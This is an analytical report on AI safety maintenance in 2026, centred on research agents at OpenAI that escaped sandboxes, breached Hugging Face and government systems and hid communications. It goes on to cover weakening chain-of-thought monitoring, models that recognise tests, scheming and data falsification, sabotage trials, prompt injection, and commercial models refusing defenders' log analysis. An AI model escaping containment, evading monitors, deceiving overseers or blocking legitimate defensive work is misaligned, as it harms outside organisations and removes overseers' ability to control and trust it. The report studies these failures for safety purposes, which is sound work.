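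The review's independence was also limited. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The review did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* calls these terms extremely restrictive and wants neutral investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism is fair regarding the repairs, because the public has mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

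### Repair and restart

OpenAI needed several attempts to shut everything down. Its alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but agents stole more credentials at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack, but it then found another checkpoint, which it shut down on 29 July.

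The company has since introduced a stricter rule under which responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the activity by about 12:35, two hours before the agents took the further credentials. It would have helped more on the evening of 8 July, when the message board was still small. But the rule only takes effect if a person or an automatic monitor raises an alert.

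OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging but probably too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, and an unfamiliar failure would be harder to detect.

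OpenAI also found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It had left these out of the tests, along with its filters against dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without restrictions. METR reports that these tests launched tens of thousands of agents. At that scale, a few could still compromise outside systems even with the hundredfold reduction, and one agent's discovery can help the others.

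The longer repair required OpenAI to change how it runs its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company had moved some work to more isolated systems and was deciding case by case what could resume. A significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, including its largest planned training run. Ongoing monitoring also required roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covered.

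OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. The table below applies the formula to the main intervals, with a doubling time of four months.

| Interval | Days | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access (26 May) to the alert that led to attribution (19 July) | 54 | 1.4 times |
| That alert to attribution (20 July) | 1 | 1.01 times |
| First unauthorised internet access to restart of the largest run (28 August) | 94 | 1.7 times |
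| First unauthorised internet access to restart after the second pause (1 October) | 128 | 2.1 times |

These factors describe the general trend and probably overstate growth at OpenAI, which held back some of its own training for part of the time. A pause gives repairs time to catch up, and the formula does not account for this because *T* is fixed. Developers that did not pause could continue at the usual rate.

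### The second breach and the second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it had contained the incident. It stopped training its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to its newest model.

Accounts differ on when the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, which means the pause began on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI may have stopped the affected work first and widened the pause later.

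Before restarting, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents left their sandboxes and reached the live internet by using unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some passed information between systems that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

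This red-teaming was a better check than the one in early July because it looked for new escape routes as well as the known ones. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests after rebuilding one program, and agents escaped within two days. The red-teaming also showed that agents could still escape after weeks of work on isolation, so the August repairs had left much undone.

OpenAI then made a broader change. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, and that OpenAI considers training without internet access the responsible approach for now. This is closer to removing a whole class of faults than to blocking one route at a time. However, many of the agents that escaped in May and July were also supposed to be offline. The new policy will work only if the barriers keeping agents offline hold, and OpenAI expects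 that more capable models could find weaknesses its security teams have missed.

The tests also revealed a long delay in the release stage. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. People using the released version therefore remained exposed for more than half a year after the error was corrected.

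### Incidents that came to light late

After July, OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Condon describes two of the cases involving the US government, both from the summer. In one, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In the other, they reposted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being asked. The outside evaluator Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

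The delays were long in other cases too. Agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June, but their developer did not learn of it until August, and the government not until 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations, beginning in April. A breach by Google's models in May was not confirmed until September. Amodei describes the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

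In the Medicare case, the dates imply that one to three months passed before anyone at the developer knew about the failure. The Anthropic and Google dates are less informative, because a company may know about a fault for some time before disclosing it. They do show how long other developers had to wait to learn from the failure and check their own systems for it. OpenAI first restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, before Anthropic had disclosed that its own tests had gone wrong in a similar way.

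These late discoveries also make the backlog hard to interpret, because reviewing old records raises the number of known faults even if a company's systems are getting safer. The count is useful only with the dates when the faults occurred, which OpenAI has not published for most of the organisations it informed.

### Whether the cycle worked

There is a reasonable case that safety maintenance kept pace in these incidents. OpenAI's own alert exposed the July activity, and the company traced it to the Hugging Face attack within about a day. It stopped the tests, delayed expensive training runs, published a detailed account and let outside investigators in. It stopped again in September and tried to break its own repairs before restarting. OpenAI had also reported in July that a new, more persistent model often kept looking for ways around its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped.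 It described how it had dealt with problems of this kind. The damage from all these incidents appears to have been small.

The first evidence against maintenance keeping pace is how OpenAI handled early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. Agents reached the internet without permission in May, again in July after a repair, and again in September after a much larger repair. They used a different weakness each time, so a developer that counted flaws could report that it had fixed every known one while the same kind of failure kept happening.

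Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack on its systems, but OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised internet access about six weeks earlier, and the company's responders knew about the message board on 27 June. OpenAI had much of the information it needed but did not treat it as urgent. It might have prevented the attack by stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June and keeping it stopped until somebody understood why agents were sending each other messages. Faster diagnosis or retraining after 19 July could not have prevented it.

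On this evidence, the cycle worked badly until senior staff recognised a serious fault, and well after that. The September breach suggests some improvement, because OpenAI stopped the work much sooner and has reported no outside damage, but it is one case and most of the details come from the company. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the independent investigators, calls the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, people who act only after a conspicuous failure would have few further chances to learn from one.

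Developers have been trying to close the gap since October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for every stage of a model's life, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal use. The models under test in July had lacked several of the protections OpenAI gave its customers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could raise an early warning that a company's own staff had set aside.

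Outside verification still lags behind repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

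## Whether faults can still be found in more capable models

OpenAI had warnings about its agents in May and June 2026 and failed to act on them in time. A fault that produces no warning is worse, because the model looks safe and developers don't know to fix it. Developers find faults mainly by testing models before release and monitoring them in use. Both methods are becoming less reliable as models improve.

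### What a clean test record can prove

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* at the same confidence therefore takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 10,000 trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. Over a billion uses, that rate would produce 300,000 failures. The real number could be zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to show it. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials with no failures.

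The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's tests of its newest model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation built from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced a new final step for every task, and an automatic monitor graded the steps for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference too large to put down to chance. Neither received a level-4 flag, which marks an action as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, Astra's rate of level-4 behaviour is probably below 1 in 18,000, which still allows up to about 55,000 cases in a billion similar tasks.

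Better behaviour also makes the remaining faults harder to find. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked through this problem for ordinary software. They considered requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other reason to trust it, they put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at

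*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Someone would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion. By the same reasoning, 10,000 trials without a failure give about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion uses without one.

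Repairing faults as they are found helps less and less, because the faults that show up most often tend to be found and removed first, leaving the rare ones. In one military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that almost 12 times as much total testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

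AI developers have an advantage over the engineers of 1993 because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They could feasibly test a model on a billion short conversations, though not on a billion week-long projects. But the calculation also requires that the tests resemble real use and that somebody recognises any failure, and running more trials doesn't guarantee either. Littlewood and Strigini's other route to high confidence is strong prior knowledge, such as a well-understood theory of how the design behaves. For AI, Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI.

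### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results no longer indicate how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which announce the same joint study, give some of the clearest evidence that this happens.

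The study concerned *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. As a stand-in, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow range of situations to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these evaluations separately to be unlike the training.

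| | o3 before training | o3 after | o4-mini before training | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being in a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but the models also mentioned being in a test more often. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. Removing the reasoning about being in a test made covert actions more common, and adding such reasoning made them rarer. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

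The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested. If every sample in which o3 mentioned a test after training would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, the same assumption would account for 5.5 of 8.4 points. Most of o3's improvement must therefore have come from better behaviour or unstated awareness of being tested, and these figures cannot separate the two. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the training only cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI does not fully understand why this fall was proportionally smaller, and the two measurements use different methods.

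Capability training, like training against deception, can make models more aware that they are being tested. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capability, the share of samples that mentioned being in a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If ordinary training has this effect, awareness will keep rising as developers make models more capable, whether or not they do any safety training.

Later work supports this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The scores depend partly on the choice of records,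 because the judgements also varied with which model had produced a real-use record. The benchmark also measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model may never consider the question on its own or may ignore the answer.

Researchers disagree about how often a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did, and another by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. These findings are a good reason not to dismiss every result from a model that mentions a test, but they do not overturn the o3 experiment, in which directly changing the reasoning also changed the behaviour.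 The effect probably differs between models and tasks, so testers have to measure it each time.

Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

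If a model recognised a random half of its tests and behaved well in those, the other half would still be informative, and the limit from the rule of three would only double. But recognition may not be random. Scenarios in which a model could do serious harm may look especially artificial, so the model may recognise the tests that matter most, and running more of them would not help.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a simulated network, the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly judges them to be fake, those attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But the institute notes that in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside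 their instructions. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while treating it as part of a test.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic. OpenAI's simulation started from real staff requests, and a judge model comparing simulated records with the originals picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improved alignment than Apollo's artificial scenarios could provide, but it depends on the monitor that assigned the flags by reading the models' chains of thought.

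### Reading the chain of thought

A developer that distrusts a model's behaviour in tests can look at the reasoning behind it. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, another AI system reads what the model writes as it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, argues that this works because language models of the standard design have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and because they have struggled to leave information out of it even when told to. Pachocki adds that, in training, OpenAI rewards the results of reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

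In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used chain-of-thought monitoring to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. This was encouraging for safety maintenance because it suggested that developers could use an older, better-understood model to supervise a newer one.

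The paper also found that penalising visibly bad reasoning during training could teach the model to hide its intentions and continue cheating. A developer that finds a fault by reading the chain of thought therefore has to be careful about using the same evidence to repair it, because penalising the bad reasoning may remove the warning and leave the fault in place. It is safer to correct whatever rewarded the cheating, such as a flawed scorer, and keep the chain of thought for checking whether the correction worked.

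In July 2025, researchers from several competing laboratories endorsed further work on the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), while accepting that it lets some misbehaviour through. Pachocki now writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line between what it grades and what it leaves alone.
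- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without writing out any reasoning, so there is less for a monitor to read.

OpenAI's measurements of Astra support the last two. To test how well models can control their reasoning, the company gave them ordinary exam questions with an instruction about how to write that reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had welcomed the low scores of earlier models in an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but Astra's score is too high to offer the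 same reassurance.

The UK institute's tests suggest that the time horizon of models working without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought are often shorter than Sol's and leave out evidence that a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons at greater length, though its explanations remained misleading in some tests. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

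OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the decline alongside the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The decline makes this claim harder to check, because much of the evidence comes from tests that Astra may recognise and from monitors that read its chain of thought, which now contains less incriminating information. But some of the evidence is visible in the models' actions alone, such as a test in which Astra never tried to get around a blocked action, while Sol did in 5% of runs. Astra is probably better behaved in the situations OpenAI tested, but OpenAI is now less able to check whether this holds in others.

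OpenAI notes that the worst results came from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a difficult task needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that harm requiring long thought would still leave a trace. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, considers OpenAI's claims about this limit unjustified. The objection has some force, because testers would also find no hidden reasoning if a model had hidden it well.

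In one of these tests, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage copies of OpenAI's services while doing a real coding task. A monitor built for the test, with access to the full record, caught almost every successful attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to summon the security team.

OpenAI does not know why control has risen so sharply. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that the model's new architecture did not cause the difference. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) explains that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so more of the thinking can happen without words. Outside experts feared that other companies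 would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, another LessWrong commentary, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year. This is a guess based on one sharp change between models, which OpenAI is trying to reverse in future training. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalises.

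### Other ways to find faults

Automated red-teaming does not depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red to look for inputs that make its models misbehave. Because the attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random, it can find rare ones far sooner than the rule of three would suggest. Searching also makes it harder to interpret a test that finds no failures, because the model may be safe or the attacker may have been too weak.

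Looking for faults by attacking a system works best when success is easy to recognise, as with *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document try to redirect an agent. After OpenAI trained Astra against such attacks, the model resisted 99.79% of them in internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. In tests by the outside company Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. In late September, agents that OpenAI had told to break out of its research systems also found flaws its staff had not known about. The faults found this way are mostly ways into or out of a system. A hidden goal is harder to find because an attacker needs some idea of what to look for.

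A model's internal activity could in principle reveal things that the model never writes down. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This shows that the models represent the distinction internally, but a monitor with a score near 0.7 would miss many cases or raise many false alarms.

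Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic, in work published in 2025 and 2026, also found that strengthening or suppressing internal signs of test awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety. This method directly addresses evaluation awareness, because testers can examine how a model would act if it did not recognise the test.

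These methods have caught unspoken awareness and a fault that researchers had planted. Finding a fault that nobody planted is harder, because researchers do not know which pattern to look for or whether they have found the whole fault. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that use both a model's internal activity and its chain of thought. If developers then trained models to pass those monitors' checks, they might repeat the problem that Baker and colleagues found.

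Outside evaluators have found faults that a company's own tests missed. OpenAI planted tempting targets near some very difficult hacking tasks, and Astra never attacked them, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. But in one set of the UK institute's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI had warned that its own result was limited evidence about other tasks. METR and Redwood Research, working with access to OpenAI's internal systems, also found the weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the company's monitors.

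Access largely determines what such evaluators can find. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought for only two days, and had to compare the model with GPT-5.5 because it had no such access to Sol. In a July 2026 note, Apollo argued that third parties should routinely evaluate models during training. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for longer periods, could do this. They would still rely on many of the same tests and monitors as the company, so more access will help less if models keep getting better at recognising the tests and there is less reasoning to monitor.

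## Whether repairs hold, generalise and reach every copy

Better access helps outside evaluators find faults, but the developer still has to repair them. A repair can fail because attackers find a way around it, because it works only in situations like those used in training, or because some copies of the model never receive it.

### New attacks on a repaired Go program

The board game Go offers favourable conditions for a repair to hold. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games. Even so, in 2023 researchers trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker lost to human amateurs but won these games by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo.

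Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the blind spot. The first was the fix KataGo's developer had already made, which added positions from the attack to the program's training. The second was more thorough. The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type had caused the blind spot. They then trained new attackers against each program.

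| Defence | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The last column gives results for the programs at their strongest, when they search about a thousand times as much per move as KataGo needs to outplay humans. With less search, new attacks won 91% of games against the first defence and 90% against the second. Training these attackers took 6% and 26%, respectively, of the computing power used to train the programs they beat.

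Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original. Human players find the differences trivial, but KataGo had learned to counter the examples it had seen without learning what they had in common.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched modestly, but in only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. They suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, though nobody had shown this.

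The language model GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection much better than its predecessor did, but some of Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded. The Go study suggests that attackers' success rate can rise again once they have had time to study the repaired model. A low success rate in tests against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a repair will hold.

### Patching an operating system

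Ordinary software gives more reason for hope. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) examined seven and a half years of security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. Of the 140 flaws it traced to the versions that introduced them, 87 had been present since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports put the expected rate at one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. By the model's estimate, about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found by then.

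This was slow progress, since half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter had no record of the searchers' effort or skill, so the fall in reports could also mean that people were searching less.

Other studies suggest that software can become more secure with age, but does not always do so. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that flaws were being found at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter reply that his dates for the flaws were less reliable than theirs. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and found that both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall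 in security bugs across many software projects, as some improved over time and others got worse.

OpenBSD had the advantage of a stable code base. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the first. A programmer fixes a flaw by changing a few lines, which leaves one fewer flaw to find unless somebody reintroduces it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of a workshop of security and AI specialists. It explains that weaknesses in AI models usually come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method, not from a faulty line of code that can be corrected. Repairing a weakness may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at ordinary work, or may be impossible. A repair to one version of a model may also fail on another. Musser and colleagues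 expected developers to leave some models in use with known weaknesses and to concentrate on limiting the damage.

The OpenBSD figures illustrate how much it matters that developers keep replacing their models. If people had found two-thirds of the old flaws, there were about 129 in total. Only five of these, about 4%, were repaired or reported in the six months before the next version came out. If the team had rewritten the whole system every six months and introduced as many flaws each time, it would have removed only about 4% of them before each rewrite.

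AI developers are in a somewhat better position because they can reuse tests and training data on the next model, and automated searches find flaws much faster than people could in 1998. But OpenBSD's long decline in reported flaws came from repeatedly searching the same code, and few AI models stay in use long enough for that.

### Repairs that work in chat but not elsewhere

A repair can also stop the original fault without changing how the model behaves in other settings. In November 2025, Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat by reward hacking. Their misbehaviour had spread beyond cheating, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of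 it remained in some tests of agentic work, where the model carries out tasks with tools.

Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that exploiting the scorer is allowed. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission weakens this association. The method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic began using it to train its released Claude models. A variant that rewrote old training records to include the permission worked less well, especially on agentic tasks.

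Short training conversations are one reason for the gap between chat and agentic work. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current safety training concentrates on short exchanges and does little to shape how a model behaves over a long task. Developers then have to assume that good behaviour will carry over when they connect the model to tools and other software.

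Training on more agentic tasks may not be enough to close the gap. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learning to imitate a teacher that worked safely with learning to imitate one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, learning which files are safe to delete doesn't teach a model which payments are safe to make. If this is right, developers would need better ways for models to represent the connection between a task and its dangers.

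Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common repairs remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They trained models on harmful material such as insecure code, then compared the models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to questions containing cues that resembled that material.

Diluting the harmful material with harmless examples mostly hid the problem. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test but 22.3% of the time with the cues. These answers included dangerous advice and deception on subjects unrelated to code.

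Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 such examples, the rate of misaligned answers to questions with the cues fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate for questions without the cues. Even a small rate matters for a model that people use millions of times a day.

Inoculation gave mixed results. Even after training on its own outputs, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the instruction from training reappeared. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data lowered its rate under the same kind of cue to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

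These were small experiments that did not use reinforcement learning, so the rates may not apply to models trained at full scale. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's method did better partly because its models learned from their own outputs and reasoned in writing throughout. They also consider reward hacking less harmful than the faults they planted. However, testers who do not know what was wrong with the training data are unlikely to guess which cues will bring the fault back.

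Cleaning the data before training may not solve the problem either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes agents trained on records from a model that had been told to misbehave. The agents picked up misalignment even when the harmful actions had been removed from the records. The remaining steps may transmit it, perhaps through the choice and order of tools, but the researchers had not established how this happens.

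### What later training does to earlier repairs

Developers keep training models after repairing them, and customers often train them further for their own purposes, which can undo the repair. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reviews studies in which a few hostile examples removed models' safety training, and others in which harmless data weakened it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* reports that, after further training, all the models it compared did worse on tests of bias, toxic language, truthfulness and dangerous knowledge, including some trained on data made without deliberately harmful actions. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not fall, so a developer that checked only capability would have missed the damage.

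Plaut's own experiment was more encouraging. He used four small open-weight models and 144 simulated tasks in which a reasonable request could go wrong, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. The models initially did badly because they tended to act before gathering enough information. He trained them to be safer, then trained them to be more helpful, and measured how much of the gain in safety survived:

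persistence = (*S*₁₂ − *S*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂).

Here *S*₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, *S*₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and *S*₁₂ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means the model kept all the gain from safety training, and 0 means it ended up no safer than if it had skipped that training. The average was 0.84.

A 16% loss from one round of training is modest, but losses could build up. If each further round preserved 84% of what remained, only about half the gain would be left after four rounds. Plaut did not test this, and later losses could be smaller or larger. His result does not contradict the earlier studies, which mostly measured whether models refused harmful requests. Taking care over a legitimate task may withstand later training better than refusal does, perhaps because it overlaps more with being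 helpful.

Plaut also found that, across all the ways of training the models, those that scored higher on safety scored lower on helpfulness, and the relationship explained 77% of the variation. This trade-off remained even when models were trained for both at once. Yet the training data included solutions that did well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, so the trade-off may reflect a weakness of the training method rather than being unavoidable.

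A model that refuses too much can make people less safe. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse their logs with leading commercial models. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes them as saying that the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. The attacking agents had run without OpenAI's filters, so the commercial models' safeguards hindered only the defenders.

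### Copies that nobody can recall

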